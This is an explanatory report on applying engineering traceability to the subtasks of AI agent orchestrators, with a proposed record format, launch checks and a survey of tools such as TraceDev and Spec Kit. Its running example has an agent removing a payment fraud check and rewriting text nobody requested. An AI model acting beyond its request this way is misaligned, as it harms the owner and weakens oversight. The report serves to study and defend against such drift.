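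Lutz's sample probably understates what tracing can do, because it contains only errors that remained when engineers assembled and tested the spacecraft. It leaves out any faults that reviewers had already found by following links, and any missing child requirements that someone had added at a design review. The accident cases have the same bias, because successful landings aren't investigated.

A direct test would compare the safety records of products with good and poor traceability links. That would be hard in aviation, because serious accidents are rare and manufacturers generally have to show regulators their links before an aircraft may fly. The 737 MAX had passed that process. The safety benefit therefore remains plausible but unmeasured. These cases suggest that it would come mainly from links to hazards, stated reasons, and a review of both whenever something changes.

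## What would a trace record for AI subtasks contain, and how would the check run?

The design below applies the engineers' rules and the auditors' findings to AI subtasks. Nobody has tested it as a whole. Researchers have proposed several of its parts separately, mostly to stop agents from misusing their access or to explain afterwards what an agent did.

In this design, each subtask has a record, and a program reads the record before it lets a subagent start. The program follows fixed rules and needs no language model. It can check that the record is complete and that its links lead back to the person's objective, but a person or a model has to judge whether the links are true.

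### The fields of a record

Suppose that the subagent responsible for T1, compressing the images, gives part of the job to a subagent of its own. The new subtask, T1.1, could have this record:

| Field | Entry for T1.1 | Practice or finding behind the field |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask | T1.1: convert the product photographs to a smaller file format | Numbers that show an item's place in the hierarchy |
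| Objective clause | O1: checkout page loads in under 2 seconds | SBInet requirements that had a parent but no path to the top |
| Immediate parent | T1: compress the images | Links between adjacent levels in DO-178C |
| Kind of link | Contributes to | Causal links in planning, which show what a step supplies |
| Reason | Photographs make up most of the data the page downloads | Satisfaction arguments; Verocel's commentaries on unclear links |
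| Acceptance test | The photographs total less than 250 kilobytes and look the same side by side | SBInet's verification methods |
| Author | The subagent responsible for T1 | Wrong links from separate quality teams at BAE Systems |
| Approver | A reviewer who didn't write the record | Independent checks at Levels A and B of DO-178C |
| Version of the objective | 1 | Approved versions of requirements in aviation |

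The kind of link matters because some useful subtasks don't themselves help meet any clause. A subtask contributes to a parent if its result helps meet that parent. It enables another subtask if that subtask needs its result, as T2 needs the test copy from T5. It checks a parent if it tests whether the parent holds, as comparing the page before and after the work would do for O2.

Some orchestrators already write part of this down. The orchestration rules in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation between agents, call for focused subtasks and for instructions that a subagent can follow without further context. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) attaches a contract to each delegated task. Its example lists the objective, success criteria, a budget, a deadline, and how many more levels of delegation are allowed, but has no field for a parent or a reason. The contract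 is also optional, and an agent that doesn't understand it just does the task.

The closest match for the parent field comes from computer security, where *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a permission that includes its purpose and the permission it came from. An agent can pass on only a narrower permission, and the new purpose must fall within the old one.

The objective clauses need a few fields too. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes turning a request into a structured, versioned object with acceptance criteria and rules for when to ask a person. In its example, an agent has to rebook a business trip because a meeting has moved. If the meeting time is missing, the object's rules require the agent to ask. For O1, the empty fields would be the device and the connection on which the page must load in 2 seconds. Anybody can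 see an empty field, whereas an orchestrator can silently guess at something a prose request leaves out. The proposal is conceptual, and Armesto and Kolb don't test whether it helps.

### Why a record names the clause as well as the parent

A program could reach the objective from the immediate parents alone by following one link after another. Engineers also trace requirements this way. The systems engineering training firm PPI (2021) explains in its template for traceability tables that links run between adjacent levels and that engineers can join them into longer chains.

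The trouble is that every link in a chain has to be right. If each link is right with probability p, and errors are independent, a chain of k links is right with probability p^k:

| Accuracy of each link | 1 link | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 96% | 92% |

If 95% of links are right, the whole chain of links between a clause and a subtask four levels below it would be right only about 81% of the time. For the whole chain to be right 95% of the time, each link would have to be right 98.7% of the time.

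The errors probably aren't independent, because the same model may write every link and repeat the same misreading. If each of four links is right 95% of the time, the whole chain is right between 80% and 95% of the time, depending on how the errors overlap. It is 80% if no chain ever contains more than one error, and 95% if the four links always fail together.

A subtask can also be poorly justified even when every link above it is correct. Suppose the subagent working on T2 creates a subtask to try the late-loading script in older browsers. The subagent assigned to that subtask creates another to compare commercial browser-testing services, and the next subagent creates one to write a report on their prices. Each subtask serves the one above it, but a report on prices does very little for the checkout page. Someone who sees the last subtask next to its immediate parent will find it reasonable,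 but someone who sees it next to O1 will probably ask what it is for.

The direct link to the clause therefore serves as a second check on the chain. Suppose the link is also right 95% of the time, independently of the chain. For subtasks four levels down, both would then be wrong in about 1% of cases. They would disagree in up to 22% of cases, and somebody would have to review those. That much review is a good reason to keep hierarchies shallow.

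The comparison works only if the author judges the clause afresh from the person's own words. If a program copies the clause from each parent to its children, the direct link and the chain always agree, so the comparison finds nothing. In the system of Tran-Truong and colleagues, purposes look like file paths. An agent that may summarise a contract can give a formatting agent the purpose "contract.summarize/format", and every purpose further down must begin the same way. This keeps the original purpose visible at every level, but each agent can inherit it without considering it.

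A subagent has to see the objective to judge its subtask afresh. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), a framework that divides research tasks among agents, gives each orchestrator the original task, its own part of that task, and descriptions of the relevant levels in between.

### The procedure

The program and the people around it would work through six steps. Each follows from a rule or finding in engineering.

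1. Divide the person's request into numbered clauses, keep the exact words beside the numbers, and store the list as version 1 once the person has confirmed it. Aviation developers call an approved version of this kind a baseline. The FAA's guide shows that DO-178C has a section on baselines and traceability and another on controlling changes.
2. Before a subagent starts, follow the links in its record up to a current clause, and refuse to start it if they don't reach one. GAO followed SBInet's links in this way and found many that stopped halfway.
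3. If a subtask has no parent but its author gives a reason for it, send it to a reviewer outside the chain of agents that created it. DO-178C requires this for derived requirements. NASA also wants a justification for any requirement that doesn't trace directly to a higher one.
4. List the orphans and the uncovered clauses before work begins and after every change to the plan. These are the two directions of tracing, and the repetition follows Rempel's case for continuous assessment.
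5. When the person changes a clause, mark every link that leads to it as doubtful. Hold back further work on the affected subtasks until their authors have confirmed or dropped them. An older edition of NASA's handbook lists this among the uses of trace data, which show what a change affects and whom to notify.
6. Close a parent only when it has passed its own acceptance test and every child has either passed its test or left the plan for a recorded reason. SBInet's office closed parents without looking at their children.

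For step 2, the program has to control the launch of subagents. In *AOrchestra*, a single action creates a subtask and starts its subagent, so the check would have to be part of that action.

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) defines 30 properties for agent systems, including a very similar rule that a subtask may start only if the plan already contains it. None of the 30 requires a subtask to serve the request, so T4 could start as soon as the orchestrator wrote it into the plan.

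Allegrini and colleagues also use the word "parent" differently from requirements engineers. For them, a subtask's parents are the subtasks that must finish before it starts, so T5 is a parent of T2. In requirements engineering, O1 is the parent of T2 and closes after it. A program that confused the two senses would make T2 wait for O1 while O1 waited for T2, and neither would finish.

The reviewer in step 3 can be a person or another agent. According to an analysis published by the FAA, DO-178C relies on a separate safety process. For agents, that means the reviewer needs its own knowledge of the shop and must not report to the orchestrator. An agent that knows only what the orchestrator has told it will tend to find the same things reasonable as the orchestrator does.

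A person who had to approve every parentless subtask would soon stop reading them. Armesto and Kolb suggest approving rules instead of individual actions. The shop's owner could decide in advance that any agent may make a private copy of a page if the copy uses the payment service's test mode and is deleted within a day. The owner would still review anything outside the rule.

Armesto and Kolb also point out that steps that are acceptable individually may not be acceptable together. An organisation may let the same person draft and approve payments, but not draft and approve the same payment. The reviewer therefore needs to see the whole list of subtasks as well as the one that needs approval.

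### The check on the checkout page

The orchestrator submits records for its five subtasks, and the program reports:

| Item | What the record contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T1: compress the images | Contributes to O1 | May start |
| T2: load the payment script later | Contributes to O1; needs T5 | Waits for T5 |
| T3: remove the fraud check | Contributes to O1 | May start |
| T4: rewrite the product descriptions | No link; reason: the old text is clumsy | Orphan; goes to the reviewer |
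| T5: build a private test copy | No parent; enables T2 | Derived in the DO-178C sense; goes to the reviewer |
| O1: page loads in under 2 seconds | Children T1, T2 and T3 | Covered |
| O2: customers see no change | No children | Uncovered |

T5 goes to the reviewer even though it has a link to T2, because that link doesn't reveal what else the copy might do.

As before, the reviewer rejects T4 and approves T5 on condition that the copy is temporary and uses test payments. The approval should cover only the copy described to the reviewer. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a gate that ties each approval to the exact details the reviewer saw. If the subagent later tries to connect the copy to the live payment service, it needs a new approval.

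The orchestrator still has to deal with O2. It passes O2 to every subagent as a limit and adds T7, which checks O2 by comparing the page before and after the work.

T3 passes because its record is complete, its link is true, and the owner's list has no clause about security. Step 6 could still stop it if the orchestrator leaves T3 until last and T1 and T2 alone are enough for O1 to pass its test. Under that step, the program can't close O1 while T3 is open, so the orchestrator would have to drop T3 or explain why the shop still needs it. But if T3 ran first, the fraud check would be gone before step 6 applied.

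Now suppose the owner decides that 3 seconds is fast enough. The program stores version 2 of the objective and marks the links from T1, T2 and T3 to O1 as doubtful. It also marks the link from T5 to T2, since nothing else needs the test copy, but it doesn't mark T7's link because O2 hasn't changed. By the earlier estimates, T1 alone would bring the page from 3.4 to 2.7 seconds, so the orchestrator can confirm T1 and drop T2, T3 and T5. If a subagent has already built the test copy, the orchestrator needs to add a subtask to delete it.

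If the owner had asked for 1.5 seconds instead, the three subtasks would still serve O1 but would not be enough, because together they reach only 1.6 seconds. A simple list of links would still show O1 as covered. Marking the links as doubtful makes someone redo the arithmetic.

Security systems handle a cancelled task more strictly. In *DelegateGuard*, cancelling a permission cancels everything beneath it, because a subagent may otherwise resume work after the orchestrator's task has ended. Each permission there has at most one parent, but a subtask can have several, so when the owner drops a clause, the program should hold back only the subtasks that serve no other clause.

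### Which pieces of work need a record

Agents carry out subtasks in much smaller steps. A subagent that compresses images may list the files, open each one, run a conversion program and save the results, with a separate tool call for each step. A designer has to decide whether each call needs its own record.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 71 works on tracing what agents do. Their paper, *From Agent Traces to Trust*, lists several levels of detail for trace records, from a whole run down to individual words. They consider coarse records enough for a general audit and tool-call records more useful for enforcing safety rules. They argue that the right level depends on how risky the work is and how long its effects last.

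Some single calls clearly deserve a record, unlike the call that listed the image files. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) includes an example in which an airline's agent cancels a booking. The cancellation traces back through the customer's "yes" and the agent's question to a numbered clause of the airline's policy that requires explicit confirmation. A customer who disputes the cancellation will want that record.

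NASA gives similar advice to small projects. Those that lack the resources to trace everything equally may rank their requirements and put more effort into tracing the important ones, starting with safety. For agents, that could mean a full record for each delegated subtask and for each tool call that deletes, sends or publishes something, or makes a payment. For every other call, the program would log only the subtask it belongs to.

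Records for subtasks alone would miss many unauthorised actions. The subagent working on T1 could rewrite the product descriptions while it has the shop's files open, without creating a subtask, so no record for T4 would exist. Most of the unauthorised actions in *SNARE* happened in much this way, alongside the requested work. The program can use the log of tool calls to list the files changed under each subtask, and a text file stands out in a job about images.

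Subtasks can also be too large. An orchestrator could create a single subtask, "improve the checkout page", and link it to O1. The link would be accurate, but the subtask would include everything from T1 to T4. As a practical limit, each subtask should have a single acceptance test that somebody could run without looking at the rest of the work.

### Tokens and delay

The cost depends mostly on the number of records and on whether a model reviews them. Suppose that each of the shop's five subagents makes 40 tool calls and uses 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that providers charge for. Suppose also that writing a record takes 150 tokens and that a model uses 1,000 to review it.

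| Records for | Number | Writing | Review | Added to the total of 250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated subtasks | 5 | 750 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 2.3% |
| Every tool call | 200 | 30,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens | 92% |

Reviewing costs more than writing in both rows, and a record for every call would nearly double the bill. The cost could be higher if the records stay in the orchestrator's conversation, because the model rereads the conversation at each step. Storing them in a separate file avoids most of the extra cost.

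The program's own checks take almost no time. Tran-Truong and colleagues report a delay of microseconds per decision for their monitor, which similarly compares a request with stored lists and follows links upwards. However, *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), which describes an audit trail that connects each action to the request behind it, predicts some loss of performance.

A human reviewer is much slower. If the owner takes an hour to answer the question about T5, T2 waits for an hour while T1 goes ahead. The design also has to specify what happens if nobody answers. The contracts in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* address a related problem: when a subagent breaks its limits, they can be set to reject the result or to accept it and log the violation. For approvals, a sensible choice is to refuse anything that can't be undone and to allow the rest with a note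 in the log.

### Who may write and change the record

The orchestrator should write the link and the reason when it creates a subtask, though a dedicated agent could do it instead. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes a system that generates engineering designs, in which a separate trace agent records links at each stage. At least 98% of requirements had a link in the parts of the designs that describe architecture. In the parts that describe behaviour, the share fell to 67% with two of the models, because the agent linked the transitions between states but not the states, variables or constants.

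The author of a record shouldn't be able to approve it, or to change the reason after work has begun. A correction should be a new entry beside the old one. Only the person who set the objective should be able to change its clauses.

The program should fill in everything that doesn't need judgement, such as the time, the version of the objective, and which agent started which. Wang and colleagues distinguish links that the surrounding software logs, links that a person or model infers later, and links that an agent declares about its own work. They consider declared links the weakest, and an orchestrator's reason for a subtask is a declared link, so the record should show where each entry came from. For the same reason, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* has a trusted recorder capture an agent's calls instead of relying on the agent's description of them.

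The approver field should contain more than a tick. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends never recording work as just "verified". The record should also include who checked the work, what evidence they used, how independent they were of the agent that did it, and when they stopped checking. If the same language model is both the orchestrator and the reviewer, the record should include that too.

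Whoever stores the record can also alter it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes an audit trail for agents' actions, including approvals and delegation requests, that would reveal such changes. A common technique is the hash chain, in which each entry includes a short code computed from the previous entry. If someone edits an old entry, it no longer matches the code in the next one. They could hide the edit by recomputing all the later codes, but not if somebody else has kept a copy of the latest one. Wang and colleagues found no such protection in the descriptions of the tracing systems they surveyed. A hash chain can't detect an entry that was false when the agent wrote it.

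The owner should be able to read the record from the first day, unlike SBInet's programme office, which went more than a year without access to its contractor's database.

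## Do current agent systems keep such links?

Most agent systems log what their agents did, but few record what each piece of work was for. The two kinds of record are easy to confuse because both consist of linked items and use the word "parent".

An execution trace is a log of what agents did and which agent started which. For the checkout page, it might show that the orchestrator started a subagent at 10:02, and that the subagent opened the shop's files and had rewritten 40 product descriptions by 10:09. These entries would be accurate, but they wouldn't show that the rewriting (T4) served neither clause of the owner's objective. A trace link connects a subtask to the clause it serves, so T4 would be easy to spot because it would have no link.

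Wang and colleagues draw a related distinction in their survey between what influenced an agent's step and what supports it. A false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. Two runs can also take different routes and rest on the same evidence, so a record of influence and a record of support cannot replace each other. But support here means evidence, not purpose. A customer's complaint that the product descriptions are clumsy would be good evidence for rewriting them, but doing so would still be outside the owner's request.

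### What agent logs record

Wang and colleagues say they modeled their framework partly on two older standards. One is OpenTelemetry, which records how a request passes through the parts of a distributed computer system. Its basic unit, the span, describes one operation by its name, its start and end times, and the operation that started it, which OpenTelemetry calls the parent span.

The parent span of T4 would be the orchestrator's own run. Every operation below the top one has a parent that started it, so a complete execution trace contains no orphans, even if some of the work was pointless. A program that treated parent spans as parent requirements would therefore approve everything. Developers can attach extra fields to a span, including the number of an objective clause, but they have to define the field and make the orchestrator fill it in.

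The other standard is PROV-DM, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. It describes how something was produced in terms of entities (such as files), activities, and the agents responsible for them. A record in this form could show that the new product descriptions derive from the old ones, and that the subagent acted on behalf of the orchestrator, which acted on behalf of the owner. That chain would not be enough to justify the subagent's work, because people and programs often do things on someone's behalf that the person never wanted.

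*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a more specialised log for training orchestrators. It records each run as a graph of events: an agent creates a subagent, delegates to it, exchanges messages, calls a tool, returns a result, combines results or stops. Researchers can then reward particular decisions, such as how well the orchestrator divided the task. In a curated set of 84 works, complete to May 2026, Zhang found no explicit method for training the decision to stop, which is the decision that failed in Shen and colleagues' search for the actress.

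### What the orchestrator sends to a subagent

Zhang also reviews what the large laboratories have published about their own orchestrators. Moonshot reports that its Kimi Agent Swarm can run up to 300 subagents and 4,000 coordinated steps. OpenAI describes its Codex app as a command centre for coding agents that work in parallel. Anthropic's Claude Code has built-in subagents and lets users define more, and the company has described how sixteen copies of Claude built a C compiler together. The material on Codex and Claude Code mainly covers how the agents run and what limits the surrounding software sets, so outsiders learn more about how many agents there are and how they are arranged than about why each subtask exists.

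*Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla, 2026) describes an industrial prototype of an orchestrator for the remote control rooms of mines. The orchestrator splits an operator's question into parts and passes them to specialist agents. Each specialist appears to it as a tool with a name such as ask_oee_agent (OEE is a measure of how well equipment performs), a plain-text description, and a list of the fields that a call must contain. The delegation message is therefore a tool call consisting of an agent's name and values for those fields.

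Every answer cites the calls that produced it, so an operator can see that an estimate came from the equipment agent and check it there. This works fairly well without trace links because each run answers a single question, and every call serves to answer it. With an objective like the shop owner's, which has two clauses and needs several kinds of work, a list of calls would not show which clause each one was for.

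Some systems don't even log tool calls properly. Guerin and colleagues cite a forensic analysis of systems that use the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and tools. In that analysis, investigators often could not tell from the production logs which tool an agent had called, with which values, or on which server.

### Coding tools that start from a specification

The systems closest to engineering practice are coding tools that write down the requirements before an agent writes any code. Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* that code written by AI typically has no explicit links to the requirements or prompts behind it, a gap these tools address. Agents' summaries of their changes don't always match the changes either.

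GitHub released one such tool, Spec Kit, in September 2025. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) presents the specification as a living document that developers go back to whenever something doesn't make sense. According to GitHub's current documentation, work goes through four stages (specification, plan, tasks and implementation), each producing a text file that the next one uses.

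Spec Kit's nearest equivalent to a trace check is the command "analyze", which GitHub's *Spec Kit* lists as optional and recommends running between the task list and the implementation. According to the documentation on Mintlify, its report lists the requirements with and without tasks, the tasks that match no requirement, and an overall coverage percentage, so it covers both directions of tracing. The command is a set of instructions for a language model, so the model decides which task belongs to which requirement. A copy that Reimes added to a software project also instructs the model to flag vague words such as "fast" without a measure, and anything that conflicts with the project's binding principles.

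For the shop, the report should flag T4, T5 and O2, as the traceability table did. The owner would still have to work out that T5 is useful and T4 isn't. T3 would pass unless the owner had written a binding principle that nobody may weaken a security control. In that case, the model might detect that removing the fraud check conflicts with the principle.

Nothing in this process stops the work. If the report contains a critical problem, the command recommends fixing it before implementation, but it changes no files unless the user agrees, and the user can skip the command entirely. GitHub leaves compliance gates to extensions written by its community. One extension, *Task Coverage Review*, checks the task list against the requirements as soon as the list exists, so that users don't finish every task and still have an incomplete product. It is also optional. A newer step, "converge", compares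 the finished code with the specification, plan and tasks, and GitHub advises repeating it until it reports no remaining differences. This could catch a subagent that rewrote the product descriptions when it was supposed to compress images, which a check of the task list could not.

Amazon's Kiro similarly produces one file each for requirements, design and tasks, and it writes requirements in a fixed pattern. O1 would become "WHEN a customer opens the checkout page THE SYSTEM SHALL load it in under 2 seconds". Kiro's *Feature Specs* lists traceability as one benefit of the pattern, since developers can follow individual requirements through to the implementation. The features listed in Kiro's *Specs* include an analysis of the requirements and automatic tests of the code's general properties, but no check for tasks without a requirement, so the user has to notice such tasks.

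Kiro does give that person an opportunity through the approval gates in its standard workflows, though a quick version writes all three files in one pass without them. According to Kiro, the program works out which tasks depend on which before the agents start, then runs the independent ones at the same time. It would therefore need to identify that T2 requires the test copy from T5. This is the kind of link that kept T5 from being removed in Fink and Yang's procedure, but Kiro uses it to decide the order of the work.

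### Tools with stricter rules

Some smaller tools make the link compulsory. SkillsMP's *Implementation Tasks Generator*, an open-source imitation of Kiro's method, tells the model that it has succeeded only if every requirement maps to specific tasks. Another open-source tool, described in Glama's *Specification Document Format Standards*, requires every task to name a requirement, a design component, its dependencies and its acceptance criteria. Every requirement must also appear in the design, and every design component must appear in a task. In an example from Glama's *Traceability Management*, a login requirement changes and the links identify two components and three tasks that somebody has to revisit.

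These rules would expose T4, but unlike DO-178C they don't provide for work that has a good reason but no parent requirement. The task list is invalid until T5 is linked to a requirement, and the quickest fix is to link it to O2, which would let the test copy skip review. The subagent behind T4 could just as easily claim that its task serves some requirement.

The V-Model Extension, an add-on to Spec Kit, imitates safety engineering more closely than any of these. It numbers the items at every level and builds four matrices, which pair high-level requirements, system design, architecture and low-level requirements with their respective tests. Scripts then calculate exact coverage percentages by searching for text patterns, so the calculation doesn't rely on the model that wrote the documents.

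*DO-178C*, the extension's documentation page on aircraft software, claims that the scripts inherently provide the independence that the standard requires at Levels A and B. This is an overstatement, because a text search can show that one numbered item cites another but not that it satisfies it. The page acknowledges that the scripts may need formal qualification as verification tools and that a designated engineer still reviews Level A software. It is also an unreliable guide to the standard, since its table of objectives adds up to 48 at Level A and the usual count is 71.

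Logs and trace links can also be combined. Under tikalk's *IX. Traceability*, a guideline for using coding agents, developers should link each specification to the ticket that requested it and, once the task is complete, link the ticket to the log of the agent's run. A reader can then start from the ticket and see why the work was done and what the agent did.

### A system that repairs its own missing links

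The best experimental evidence comes from *TraceDev* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a research system that creates trace links during development. It divides the work among five agents. One clarifies the requirements, one designs the program, one writes it and one tests it. The fifth, the Validator, keeps a graph of links from requirements to design and from design to code.

The requirements are use cases, which are structured descriptions of how a person uses a system, including the conditions that must hold before and after. In one example from a tourism system, the agency must have logged in before it edits an entry. ChatDev, an older multi-agent system without trace links, left this condition out of the code it generated. In TraceDev, the condition is a separate item in the graph, so the Validator can check whether any part of the design addresses it.

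The Validator builds and uses the graph as follows:

1. It extracts the actors, conditions, steps and quality requirements from the use case, and the classes, methods and messages from the design.
2. A language model looks for a design element that matches each requirement item.
3. A program analyses the structure of the code and looks for a definition or call that matches each design element.
4. The Validator lists the missing links and sends a report to the designing or programming agent, which repairs the gap. This can happen up to three times.

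Chen and colleagues compared TraceDev with ChatDev and MetaGPT, another multi-agent system, on 125 use cases from two collections. The table gives the share of test cases that the generated code satisfied.

| Use cases | Language model | ChatDev | MetaGPT | TraceDev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eTour (tourism) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.4% | 18.7% | 53.6% |
| SMOS (education) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.7% | 12.9% | 56.8% |
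| eTour | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.5% | 20.0% | 47.2% |
| SMOS | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.8% | 16.0% | 44.8% |

TraceDev differs from the other two in many ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the links. Chen and colleagues came closer to isolating it by running TraceDev without the Validator on the eTour use cases, with DeepSeek-V3.2. The share of required behaviour present in the code, as judged by a language model, fell from 54.8% to 39.9%, compared with 41.6% for ChatDev and 37.0% for MetaGPT. On this measure, the Validator accounts for all of TraceDev's advantage over ChatDev and most of its advantage over MetaGPT. But removing it also removes up to three rounds of review and repair. A reviewer that reread the code three times without any graph might have found some of the same gaps, but nobody tested this.

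The Validator also takes time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, TraceDev took 385 seconds per eTour use case, compared with 220 for ChatDev and 169 for MetaGPT. It used 11% more tokens than ChatDev but half as many as MetaGPT.

The graph doesn't include the tests, and it can show that a method exists without showing that the method does anything. If the language model wrongly matches a condition to a design element, the report omits the gap. Chen and colleagues recognise that links will contain errors and aim only for a graph that is good enough to guide repairs.

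The Validator looks for gaps in only one direction, which is its most important limit for agents that do unrequested work. It checks that each requirement has a corresponding design and that each design element has corresponding code, but it doesn't trace code back to a requirement. TraceDev produced 12 to 15 code files per use case and the other systems 3 to 6, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign of more complete and modular programs. They may be right, but tests based on the requested functions can't show whether some of those files do things that nobody requested.

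### Rebuilding the links afterwards

If a system kept only a log, someone can try to work out the purposes of the agent's actions later. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this by combining a language model with fixed rules. The model divides the user's goal into a list of small requirements that can be checked separately. The program then follows each requirement through the log and, at every step, compares whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled with whether the log contains evidence that it is.

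| | The log contains evidence | The log contains no evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent treats the requirement as settled | Grounded | Ungrounded |
| The agent treats the requirement as open | Missed evidence | Genuine gap |

The search for the actress is a case of missed evidence, because the agent kept searching when the answer was already in the log. The same label would fit an orchestrator that measured the page as fast enough after T1 and T2 but still removed the fraud check.

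The fixed rules discard any claim by the model that doesn't point to a suitable entry in the log. These rules seem to matter a great deal. Vineis and colleagues had a person reconstruct 32 runs by hand and measured how much of that reference each method recovered. Their program scored 0.816 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the same language model scored 0.061 when they asked it to fill in the whole report at once. The scoring is harsh, since one wrong detail cancels an entire entry, but 74% of the model's own reports scored zero. The 32 runs came from only 12 questions, all of which required an agent to look things up and give an answer, so the result may not carry over to agents that change files.

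Log quality also seems to matter. The program scored 0.904 on one of the agents the researchers built and 0.644 on runs from an outside collection whose logs don't show explicit calls to external tools.

Checking depends partly on when the register closes. Vineis and colleagues' design lets the agent add requirements as it discovers subgoals, although in their experiments the model wrote the full register at the start. An open register would suit a research task that takes shape gradually. In the shop, however, the agent might add "clearer product descriptions" as a subgoal, which would give T4 a parent. With a closed register, T4 would show up as a stretch of work that brought no requirement closer to being settled. T5 would too, so a reader would again have to tell them apart. Either way, the reconstruction happens after the run, when the fraud check is already gone.

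### How the systems compare

No evaluation of the systems described here shows that trace links reduce goal drift or unrequested work. The TraceDev experiment supports the narrower claim that looking for requirements with no matching design or code helps agents omit less of what the user asked for. The documentation for the specification-driven tools describes their checks but doesn't measure the effect. In the table, "left to the agent" means that any log comes from the coding agent that the tool directs.

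| System | Records who started a subtask | Records what it is for | Reports orphans | Reports uncovered clauses | Blocks work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry logs | Yes | Only if developers add a field | No | No | No |
| Mining orchestrator (Guerin and colleagues) | Yes | Only through the operator's question | No | No | Destructive actions need a person's approval |
| Kiro | Shows the status of each task | Requirements that developers can follow | Not among its listed features | Not among its listed features | Approval gates, except in the quick version |
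| Spec Kit | Left to the agent | Yes, when the model matches tasks to requirements | Yes, if the user runs the check | Yes, if the user runs the check | Only through extensions |
| V-Model Extension | Left to the agent | Yes, by number | Not part of the coverage audit | Yes, as percentages | Left to human reviewers |
| Tool with compulsory fields (Glama) | Left to the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the design | Treats the task list as invalid |
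| TraceDev | The agents work in a fixed order | Yes, from requirement to code | No | Yes | Returns gaps for repair, at most three times |
| Reconstruction (Vineis and colleagues) | Taken from the log | Inferred afterwards | Only as steps that settle nothing | Yes | No, the run is over |

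## How reliable are the links when AI models write or check them?

Language models can help with a trace record by looking for missing links once the work exists, judging whether an agent's next action serves the user's goal, or writing down why an agent created a subtask. Researchers have tested these jobs separately, and a model that does one well may do another badly.

### Finding missing links

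In trace link recovery, a program reads the requirements and code of a finished project and works out which files implement which requirement. Researchers test such programs on projects where people have already recorded the links. Precision is the share of the program's links that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct links that it finds:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

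TP is the number of correct links found, FP the number of wrong links proposed, and FN the number of correct links missed. Researchers usually care more about recall than precision, because a reviewer can reject a wrong link by reading it but may have to search the whole project for a missing one. They therefore often report F2, which combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight.

The task is hard mainly because correct links are rare. iTrust, the medical records program from Mäder and Egyed's experiment, has 131 use cases and 226 code files in the version that researchers use for these tests. That makes 29,606 possible pairs, and 286 of them, about 1%, are correct links.

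Banerjee and colleagues tested GPT-5 on iTrust and two other Java projects, the tourism system eTour and the drone software Dronology. Their baseline was an existing method that picks the 20 files whose text is most similar to the requirement, then asks the model about each one. They compared it with giving the model all the code at once and with two multi-agent arrangements. In one, a critic challenges the proposed links and an author revises them. In the other, one debater argues for links, another argues against them, and a judge decides. Of the two prompts, the cautious one asks only whether a link exists, and the broad one adds that a wrong link is better than a missed one. The table gives averages over the three projects.

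| Method | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist of 20 files, cautious prompt | 43.6% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| One agent with all the code, cautious prompt | 43.5% | 50.4% | 46.8% |
| One agent with all the code, broad prompt | 17.8% | 80.9% | 46.3% |
| Critic and author, broad prompt | 26.9% | 66.5% | 49.4% |
| Debaters and judge, cautious prompt | 35.8% | 60.2% | 50.8% |
| Debaters and judge, broad prompt | 24.5% | 71.0% | 49.5% |

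With every method, more than half of the proposed links are wrong on average. The shortlist limits recall. On iTrust it contained only 152 of the 286 correct links, so the model could not find the other 134. Giving the model all the code removes that limit, but with the broad prompt it proposed 2,119 links for iTrust, of which 245 were correct. The debate balances precision and recall better, but improves F2 by only a few points.

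One eTour use case, in which a tourist leaves feedback about a site, shows how the mistakes arise. People had linked it to six files. The single agent with the cautious prompt found four, missed two and added four wrong ones. One missed file has no mention of feedback, visits or comments. In the other, only 30 of 281 lines deal with the use case. The agent also relied on code comments, and some of eTour's are wrong because of bad translation from Italian.

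When Banerjee and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 in the shortlist method, average precision rose from 27.8% to 43.6% but recall fell from 51.0% to 42.3%, because GPT-5 proposed fewer links. The GPT-5 version dates from August 2025, and current models may do better on both measures. But the three projects have been public for years, so a model may have seen some of the answers in training.

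### How the wording of a requirement matters

Some of these errors come from the requirements themselves. Hey and Frattini (2026), in *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery*, looked for 28 kinds of supposed writing defect in the 189 use cases of eTour and iTrust. They then estimated how the defects changed the accuracy of five recovery methods, from simple keyword matching to a GPT-4o system. Only 16 of the 28 defects varied enough in the data to analyse.

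Link recovery tended to be less accurate when use cases had long steps, negative statements, or pronouns that refer back to something earlier, or when one function was spread over several use cases. Some supposed defects helped, however. For example, use cases with technical details were somewhat easier to link, probably because they share words with the code, even though textbooks tell authors to keep such details out of requirements.

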